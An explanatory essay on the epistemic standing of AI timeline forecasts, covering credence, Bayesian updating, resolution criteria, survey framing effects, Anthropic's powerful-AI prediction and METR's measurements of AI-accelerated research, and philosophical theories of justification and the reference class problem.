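# Are AI timelines beliefs or founded forecasts? How to judge predictions that cannot yet be tested

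## What an AI timeline is and why its standing is disputed

An AI timeline is a view about when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or have some very large effect on the world. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some forecasters prefer a milestone defined by its effects, such as "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Officials use timelines to decide how urgently to prepare, and students use them to decide whether a long training is still worth starting. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so nobody can yet check these views against the outcome, and informed people disagree about whether the predicted dates deserve any weight.

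### A year, a median, a distribution

People usually state an AI timeline as a single year, such as "AGI in 2030". That year may be the speaker's mode, the year she thinks most likely, or her median, the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Both come from a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the coming years, with some left for "much later or never".

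The two points can be far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The curve peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because arrival cannot come earlier than now but could be delayed by decades.

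Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five. He says a policymaker who understood the whole probability curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord concedes that this understates how informative the curve is, and he is right, because it gives a 28% probability to the current US presidential term alone.

Mixing up these numbers has already misled newspaper readers. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old most-likely year with the output of a newer model. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The group also distinguishes a model's output from an "all-things-considered" forecast,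 in which the forecaster uses judgement to correct the model. Eli Lifland, one of its members, put his own median for the full automation of coding about a year and a half later than his model's.

### Belief, credence, forecast and knowledge

Someone who says "I believe AGI will come by 2030" may be reporting any of several things, and people often run them together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes outright belief as one of three attitudes a person can take to a claim, alongside disbelief and suspended judgement. A credence is instead a degree of confidence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.2 thinks it about as likely as drawing the one marked card from a pack of five.

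How belief and credence relate is an open question in philosophy. The simplest answer is that to believe something is to hold a credence in it above some threshold. Proposals differ on what the threshold is. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one on which a person should believe whatever she finds more likely true than false, so a credence of 51% would be enough. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, explains why any threshold below certainty creates a problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a credence of 99.9% that ticket 1 will lose is surely enough for belief, and the same holds for every other ticket. Combining those beliefs gives the belief that all the tickets will lose, which everyone knows to be false.

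A common response is to deny that a person who believes each of several claims must also believe that they are all true, because small risks of error add up. By Silva's figures, twelve independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being true have only about a 28% chance of all being true. Other philosophers conclude that belief and credence are different attitudes.

Phrases like "I believe" and "we expect" do not specify how probable a timeline is. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* examines what probability the company attaches to that prediction. Some of Anthropic's statements suggest more than 50%, but others do not. The probability matters because it determines how much a miss would count against the company. If Anthropic gave the date only a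 20% chance, a miss would count little against it.

A forecast is a public statement about a specified event, ideally with a probability and a date. It need not match the speaker's credence. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says they publish probabilities that lean towards their own reading of the arguments and give less weight to other people's views, to keep forecasters from copying one another in a chain. The commenter finds it hard to separate their own views from other people's, having formed them in conversation with many people.

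Knowledge requires more than any of these. A person knows that something will happen only if it does happen, she has good grounds for thinking it will, and she is not right merely by luck. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, nobody knew that it would arrive by then, however sure they were.

Whether a prediction was justified is a separate question from whether it came true. Suppose a meteorologist studies pressure readings and satellite images and gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, but the day stays dry. Her prediction was still justified, because a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance of a dry day. Suppose that on another day her neighbour is certain it will rain because he has just washed his car, and it does. He was right, but he had no justification. Similarly, whether AGI has arrived by 1 January 2031 will be some evidence about who reasoned well, but a single outcome cannot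 settle it. A wrong prediction will count more against a person who gave 99% than against one who gave 60%.

### How evidence should move a credence

Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable takes many outcomes. If it rained on about 70 of the hundred days for which the meteorologist gave a 70% chance of rain, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match the frequencies. If it rained on only 50, she is overconfident. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that AGI forecasters get none for the event itself. A good record of predicting next year's AI test scores may not carry over to an event that happens only once.

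Calibration is a way to grade probabilities after the outcomes are known. Bayes' rule is the standard tool for updating them before then, as evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. For example, a 25% chance is odds of 25 to 75, or 1 to 3.

Suppose it rains in some town on 25 days out of 100. A resident who has looked at nothing yet gives rain tomorrow odds of 1 to 3. Then she sees her barometer fall. In this town the barometer falls before 60% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, in this case 3: the evidence is three times as probable if rain is coming as it is if rain is not. Bayes' rule then reads:

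odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the 1 to 3 odds of rain by 3 gives 3 to 3, so the chance of rain is now 50%. Counting days gives the same answer. In 100 days, the barometer fell before 15 of the 25 wet days and 15 of the 75 dry days, so half of all falls came before rain.

If the barometer had fallen as often before dry days as before wet ones, the likelihood ratio would have been 1, and even a large fall should not have changed her credence. Other people's opinions work the same way. A friend's remark that AGI will come by 2030 is evidence to the extent that he would be more likely to make it if AGI were coming by then than if it were not.

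### Guesses, founded forecasts or scenarios

The dispute is about whether evidence or sound reasoning supports the credences people hold about AGI, and what those credences are for.

Some critics hold that timelines are guesses expressed as numbers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, argues that many short timelines rest on storytelling and on models built for the occasion. A clarification added in January 2026 explains that the post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policymaking, which is a demanding standard. Under a looser definition, a measured trend together with a reason to expect it to continue is already evidence, if perhaps weak evidence, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform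 policy*, make a related complaint about estimates of human extinction from AI, though they accept forecasts of more definite AI milestones. The complaint has force because a figure such as 20% looks like the product of a method whether or not anyone used one.

Others see timelines as uncertain but founded forecasts. A founded forecast is a prediction whose stated probability is supported by evidence and reasoning that other people can inspect, whether or not it comes true. AI Futures' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three methods of dating the full automation of coding, with weights that each author assigns, and its dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Critics can challenge each method, weight or condition specifically. Near-term predictions are also checked against outcomes. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict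 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with a year's results. Ord also sees timelines as founded forecasts. He thinks that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to hold a wide probability distribution, and that a wide distribution is still informative.

An open method can still be a bad one. A forecaster may lay out every step of a calculation whose most important input she made up. Sarma and colleagues find that models that use the human brain's computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive are fragile in this way, because modest changes to one uncertain input can shift the date by decades. Whether a timeline counts as founded therefore depends on its inputs, which the predicted year alone doesn't show.

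The remaining position treats timelines as scenarios for planning. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under their direction, advise governments to stop debating precise probabilities and to ask which futures are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. They rate predictions of specific dates low for robustness, but they give high ratings to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates and to the trends in computing power and investment. They therefore keep part of the view that timelines are founded forecasts.

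A scenario can be useful without being probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that he and his co-authors chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story. As the arithmetic of the twelve claims shows, a story with many such details is almost certain to be false as a whole.

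Yet planning still depends on rough probabilities. No government can prepare for everything, and calling a future "plausible" already implies a rough estimate of its probability. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be wrong to carry on as if it will not erupt, because 20% is too high to ignore, though carrying on would be sensible if the chance were one in a million. Under the scenario view, a timeline can be less precise, which helps when precision is unavailable, but planners still need to distinguish a 20% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

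### Five people and the year 2030

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to start a four-year doctorate that would end late in 2030. Her credence that AGI will arrive by the end of that year is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This figure is not eccentric, as Ord gives about the same chance to transformative AI, a related but different milestone, within five years. He also calculates how such a chance affects a project of that length, in his case a book. If the work would be worthless should AI come first, a 20% chance of that reduces its expected value by a fifth, a loss Ruth can accept.

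Then, over a few months, five people she trusts tell her that AGI will come by the end of 2030. None of them gives a probability. Ruth comes to expect it too, and when a colleague asks her why, she names the five. If her credence is now 80%, the same reasoning would reduce the value of the doctorate by four fifths, so it matters a great deal whether the five have given her good reason to believe the claim or merely share the belief. Her case raises the following questions, and the answer to each affects the next.

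1. What did the five predict? They may have had different things in mind by AGI, and Ruth needs to know what would show on 1 January 2031 that they had been wrong.
2. What could justify a prediction about 2030 today, before anyone can see how it turns out?
3. How much of the date comes from measurements, and how much from assumptions that someone chose?
4. Which parts of the reasoning have already met a test, in predictions for years that are now over?
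5. Are these five people whose judgement on this subject is evidence, or does Ruth trust them for other reasons?
6. How far from 20% should five agreeing voices move her, and how far if four of them got the date from the fifth?
7. Did hope, fear or the wish to belong help to set the date? A sceptical forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, describes the people most taken up with near-term AGI as a group repeating ever smaller numbers to each other.
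8. What should she make of equally informed people who give much later dates, and what number should she state in the end?

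## Stating the prediction so that it can turn out wrong

Ruth's five friends all say "AGI by the end of 2030", but that phrase could refer to several different events. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December 2026, reports that many chief executives have suggested that AGI is already here, though its writer thinks such talk may be premature. If one friend uses the word as those executives do, his prediction had already come true when he made it. Another may mean machines that can do everything people do, including plumbing, in which case a shortage of good robots would be enough to make him wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, such as AI taking over AI research, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and these events could happen years apart.

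A prediction that can turn out wrong needs an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are conditions, fixed in advance, that settle whether it came true. Ruth could put this version to her friends:

> By 31 December 2030, an AI system on public sale will complete, without human help, at least 90% of a sample of research projects that doctoral students in Ruth's field finish in a year. Two named academics outside the AI industry will choose the sample and mark the work. If nobody has run the test by 30 June 2031, the prediction counts as false.

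Each friend then has to give a probability. If one answers 90% and another 30%, they never agreed. Each condition also rules out an excuse. "On public sale" stops anyone from counting a secret system as a success, and the last sentence stops the question from staying open forever. However, the test may miss something important. A friend could fairly object that AGI had arrived but nobody had run Ruth's test, so it is best to discuss that objection before 2030.

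### Wording can move the answer by decades

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about such dates, and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Its 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

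Those dates should be close together. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts' definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes an explicit instruction for machine intelligence, "Think feasibility, not adoption". Perhaps many respondents pictured adoption anyway. If so, they answered a different question from the one they were asked, and the 69-year gap shows how little a written definition affects what people imagine.

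Even when the definition stays the same, people's estimates depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the probability that a milestone would arrive by a given year, and others for the year by which it would have a given probability. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing shifts estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is more than twice the time left before Ruth's deadline.

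Comparisons between rounds are safer because the wording stays nearly the same. The median date for machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 round than in the 2022 round, and the result published in September 2026 moved it earlier again, to 2042. These shifts are more informative than any of the dates. Comparing different surveys is harder. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' median was 2030 for AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. Leaving out physical work probably explains some of the difference from 2047, but the respondents also differed, and nobody can tell from the two medians how much each factor contributed.

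### Making Anthropic's prediction checkable

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 has a date and a vivid description but no test. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, the company wrote that it expected such systems by then. Redwood Research points out that in the advice itself, Anthropic wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay that both drew on, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a still weaker claim and allowed that it could take much longer.

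The essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker does. It would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, asked what such a system would be able to automate. His answer was AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories in most fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can do none of these by the start of July 2027, a charitable reading of "early 2027", he counts the prediction as clearly false. A system that automated AI research but not office work would be neither a clear hit nor a clear miss under his criteria. He regards AI research as the minimum, partly because employees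 of AI companies could judge it fairly easily.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He put it at about 6%, mainly because the prediction required progress far faster than measured trends. One of these trends is in the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That trend implied a time horizon of about 16 hours, at 50% success, by the end of 2026.

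Greenblatt also didn't want to wait until 2027 to find out whether Amodei was right. Amodei had made one earlier prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt judged that it had failed, but he also thought it was a poor test, because AI can write most of the code without making engineers much more productive. (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI was writing more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026.) So he started from powerful AI in March 2027 and worked backwards to what the world would have to look like before then.

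| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI would do at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete an engineer's one-day task |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Usually complete a two-week task |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Usually complete a task of many months |
| December 2026 | not needed | Do virtually all research engineering without people |
| February 2027 | not needed | Do virtually all AI research and development |

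Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 was much like the March row. He reconstructed the path, and Anthropic never endorsed it, but it made both views testable within months.

### Where the prediction stands in December 2026

The evidence has shifted in Anthropic's favour but has not settled the prediction. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, spent eleven weeks studying the company from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

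Self-reports can be inflated, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, reasons backwards from the doubled pace. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of two to three, or about four to nine. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so she raises her estimate to about ten, which she calls very uncertain.

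If anything close to it is right, engineers have sped up far more than the 1.75 times that Greenblatt expected by now, and more than the September row required. He had given about a 15% chance to a speed-up of over ten times by the end of 2026. But the December row requires AI to do the engineering without people, and human researchers remain in control of the work at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Greenblatt had also written that he would raise his 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, research engineers were about three times as fast and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks.

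By his criteria, a hit means that AI can automate at least its own research and development by July 2027. It is harder to say what Anthropic would accept as a miss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains from added computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer", which runs to the middle of 2028. A system that arrived in February 2028 would fit this prediction but clearly miss the one from March 2025. Jack Clark (2026), another Anthropic founder, makes an even less checkable claim in *Import AI 477*. He thinks it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", and it is hard to imagine an observation next July that would contradict him.

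Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a numerical threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its IPO papers, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR also disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

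Outsiders cannot easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but because evidence can be withheld, good resolution criteria for AGI must also include who will judge and what evidence the judge will be able to see.

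### What one outcome can show about a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would refute it. Popper saw that probabilities fit the standard badly, because a forecast of 30% allows for either outcome. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed a methodological rule that scientists should reject a probability claim when the results they observe would be extremely improbable if it were true. People have to decide how improbable the results must be.

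Suppose one of Ruth's friends gives a 30% chance to each of ten AI milestones for the coming year. If any one of them fails, that is what he thought would probably happen. But if all ten fail, that is evidence that his probabilities were too high, because they implied a chance of 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or under 3%. For twenty failures out of twenty, the chance would be less than 0.1%. This arithmetic assumes that the milestones are independent. If all ten depended on the same new training method, they would fail together, and the ten failures would be little more evidence than one.

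A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose an observer initially places equal trust in Greenblatt's view, which puts the chance of powerful AI arriving in time at 6%, and Anthropic's, which he puts at 50%. If it does not arrive in time, that outcome had a 94% chance under Greenblatt's view and 50% under Anthropic's. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so the observer's trust in Greenblatt's view rises from 50% to 65%. If it does arrive, the ratio is 50 to 6 in Anthropic's favour, and trust in Anthropic's view rises to 89%. A bold forecast therefore gains more trust if it comes true than it loses if it fails. Greenblatt warns against changing one's mind much over this one failure, though he thinks it very important that the people who made the prediction admit it if it fails.

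### When a forecaster changes the date

A forecaster can keep moving her predicted date without being evasive. Suppose she gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. Her median is then always about five years away, so she can say "five years" every January without contradicting herself. She still risks being wrong, because a 13% yearly chance implies only a 25% chance of ten years without AGI and about a 6% chance of twenty. The moving date would be worthless if she never stated the 13% and explained each delay only after it had happened.

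The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in November 2026 and explained why. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out from METR's findings that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4%. So they treated the model as mistaken and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusions. Eli Lifland's median forecast for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Because the reasons are published, readers who distrust METR's estimate can tell which part of the reasoning behind the new date to discount.

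A forecaster who states the evidence may still have noticed it too late. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that anyone who made a large revision in November had missed earlier signs. Six weeks before, an Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The complaint is reasonable, but people can make it only because these forecasters had published numbers.

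It is also a good sign when a forecaster says in advance what would change her mind. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have taken the time horizon to eight hours by August, and reported that this had not happened. He then described several scenarios for 2026 and how he would respond to each. He expected the most likely one to move his dates slightly later and a less likely one to move them much earlier. Such shifts can balance, as they should, because a person's credence today ought to equal the average of the credences she expects she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If she knows that she will move her date later whatever happens, she should therefore move it now.

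Readers can judge Clark's latest revision in the same way. He now thinks AI that fully improves itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Part of his reason, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), is that AI has been doubling its performance about every three months on a new test of judgement in designing experiments. The test has eight tasks and does not cover the choice of which problem to work on. A reader may find this weak evidence for moving the date by a year, and can make that objection because Clark has given his reason.

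### If there is no single threshold

Some people object that no resolution criteria could make the arrival of AGI a well-defined event, because AI's abilities advance unevenly and AGI is not a single threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, while GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. On this view, AI passes people at one task in 2024, at another in 2027 and at a third perhaps in 2040, so there is no single date when it reaches "human level".

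The objection applies to loose definitions of AGI, and it explains how chief executives can announce AGI while others see none. It does not apply if AGI means AI that does every task at least as well as people. AGI then arrives on the date AI matches people at the last remaining task, regardless of the order in which it mastered the others. Uneven progress makes that date hard to predict, but the date is still well defined.

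Under this definition, AGI by 2030 can be no more likely than AI being able to do the hardest task by then, because AI must be able to do every task. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 an 80% chance, but robots that can rewire an old house by then only 30%, is contradicting themselves.

Most working definitions are a little less rigorous than this. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks, such as serving on a jury, for which being human is itself an advantage. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at "virtually all" tasks before 2028, but "virtually" leaves room for argument about the exceptions. No judge could test every task anyway, so any practical test has to rely on a sample.

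A stronger complaint is that the last task AI learns to do may be the wrong one to watch. AI could transform medicine, war or the job market years before it can rewire a house. Ruth's decision depends on when AI can do the research that her doctorate would train her to do. A friend who doesn't expect AGI until 2045, because physical work requires better robots, might still expect AI to do that research in 2029.

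## What justifies a prediction before its outcome is known

Suppose Ruth's friends accept her wording and each gives a probability. Their predictions can now turn out wrong, but Ruth has to decide about the doctorate years before anyone learns whether they do, so she needs a standard for judging them today.

### Good evidence or a good method

Philosophers have two main theories of what justifies a belief, and under both, a prediction can be justified before its outcome is known. According to evidentialism, a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) applies the same rule to disbelief and suspended judgement. For example, the evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement. The paper also describes a man whose craving for attention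 leads him to believe that someone is spying on him. His belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on this theory, only one attitude to a claim is justified for a given person at a given time. If Ruth's evidence makes AGI by 2030 about 20% likely, she is justified in having a credence of 0.2 but not in outright believing it. A friend who works at an AI company may have seen unreleased systems, so a credence of 0.6 might be justified for him on the same day. Once he tells her what he thinks, his opinion becomes part of her evidence.

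Under evidentialism, a belief can be justified even if the person hasn't looked very hard for evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss Hilary Kornblith's case of a young physicist who presents his theory to colleagues. He is so absorbed in his success that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee reply that it is, as long as he has no idea anyone objected, because his evidence hasn't changed. They think the fault lies in his character. By the same reasoning, a friend who reads only people who expect AGI soon might be justified in expecting it too. That may be a fair judgment of him, but it gives Ruth little reason to rely on him.

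The main rival theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman as the theory's turning point, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories. Goldman's examples of faulty processes include wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. For someone who states probabilities, the natural equivalent of a reliable process is one that produces well-calibrated forecasts. This theory gives Ruth a reason to distrust the friend with the narrow reading list, since ignoring objections is a poor way to reach the truth.

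The difficulty is saying which process a person used. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes it is a maple. We could describe the process she used as eyesight, as judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. All three descriptions are true, but people who fit the last one are usually wrong, because most solid obstructions aren't transparent. We can't use reliabilism to judge Smith's belief until we specify which description counts, and Conee and Feldman argue that nobody has found a principled way to choose.

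Forecasters have the same problem, and common sense doesn't settle it for them. Suppose a friend of Ruth's extends a trend in AI test scores and predicts that machines will match people in 2030. His method can be described in three ways. He has extended a measured trend, which often works for a year or so. He has extended one for four years, which works less often. He has also predicted when machines will match people, which nobody has yet done successfully. He will prefer the first description, and his critics will prefer the last. Ruth can still learn something by checking how well his method has worked under several reasonable descriptions. If it has done well under all of them, she doesn't need to decide which is correct.

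### The past guarantees nothing about any prediction

The past cannot prove anything about the future, and some people dismiss AI timelines on that ground. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. The only support for that assumption is that it has held so far, and relying on that is itself an inference from past to future. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", by which he meant only that it has done well up to now. He concluded from Hume's argument that corroboration doesn't make the theory's next prediction certain, or even probable.

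This problem affects a prediction of tomorrow's sunrise as much as a prediction of AGI in 2030, so it cannot be a reason to trust one and doubt the other. A critic of timelines needs to show that the past is a worse guide to AI than to other things.

Predictions based on past experience can fail when conditions change in a way the forecaster hasn't thought of. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the farmer, because he has fed it every day of its life, until the day he wrings its neck. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a driver who has spent her whole life in Spain and visits South Africa. She expects different speed limits, but it doesn't occur to her that cars might drive on the left. Her experience was an excellent guide to driving in Spain, but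 it didn't prepare her for this change.

### Three ways to justify a probability

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of failure undermines estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that stating a probability doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. They then argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for predictions of extinction.

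The first way is inductive, which means the forecaster counts past cases. An insurer estimates the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The method works well when the new case resembles the old ones, as with coins and, to a lesser degree, car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used. Political events are harder to predict this way. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and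 Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second way is deductive. A forecaster who has a trustworthy model of how something works can calculate a probability without having seen it happen. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a thief that night. He can be exact because he has worked out that the thief is smashing six busts of Napoleon, one after another, to find a jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

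That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster gave 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the 75th percentile estimate was 12% and the 25th percentile was 0.25%, a nearly 50-fold difference. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found speculation of the kind anyone might offer. They add that a good record on other questions does not justify such estimates.

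### Choosing the reference class

The inductive way can fail to settle a probability even when a case has many precedents, because the case can belong to several reference classes with different rates. Suppose Ruth is a doctoral student, and that 40% of all doctoral students finish within four years, 60% of those in her department do, and 75% of those with a scholarship like hers do. These figures don't show whether her own chance is 40%, 60% or 75%. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people, and the narrowest contains only Ruth, whose outcome is not yet known.

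Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem remains even if a probability only measures how sure a person feels (her credence). For her credence to be useful as a guide, it has to depend on facts about the case, and she must still choose which facts. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection in medicine. Another philosopher had proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a credence, and Devanesan replies that they would still have to decide which objective considerations matter.

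According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, though they cannot solve it for any one case. These tools can help a forecaster who predicts hundreds of AI test scores. But AGI will arrive only once, so a forecast of its date is a single case.

### From extinction to arrival dates

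AGI falls somewhere between extinction and the AI milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor think people can forecast. It is a milestone, but it may be very different from any that AI has reached before. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections therefore apply more strongly than others to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The lack of a reference class is a less serious problem for forecasts of AGI than for forecasts of human extinction. We have no series of near-extinctions to extrapolate from, but AI has already caught up with people on a series of tasks, and AGI, defined as AI that does every task, would complete that series. Past cases can therefore inform a forecast of when AI will do a month of programming unaided, because it already does shorter stretches. They are less informative about when AI will be able to run a laboratory or rewire an old house. The more a definition of AGI includes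 tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, the closer the forecast comes to the situation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

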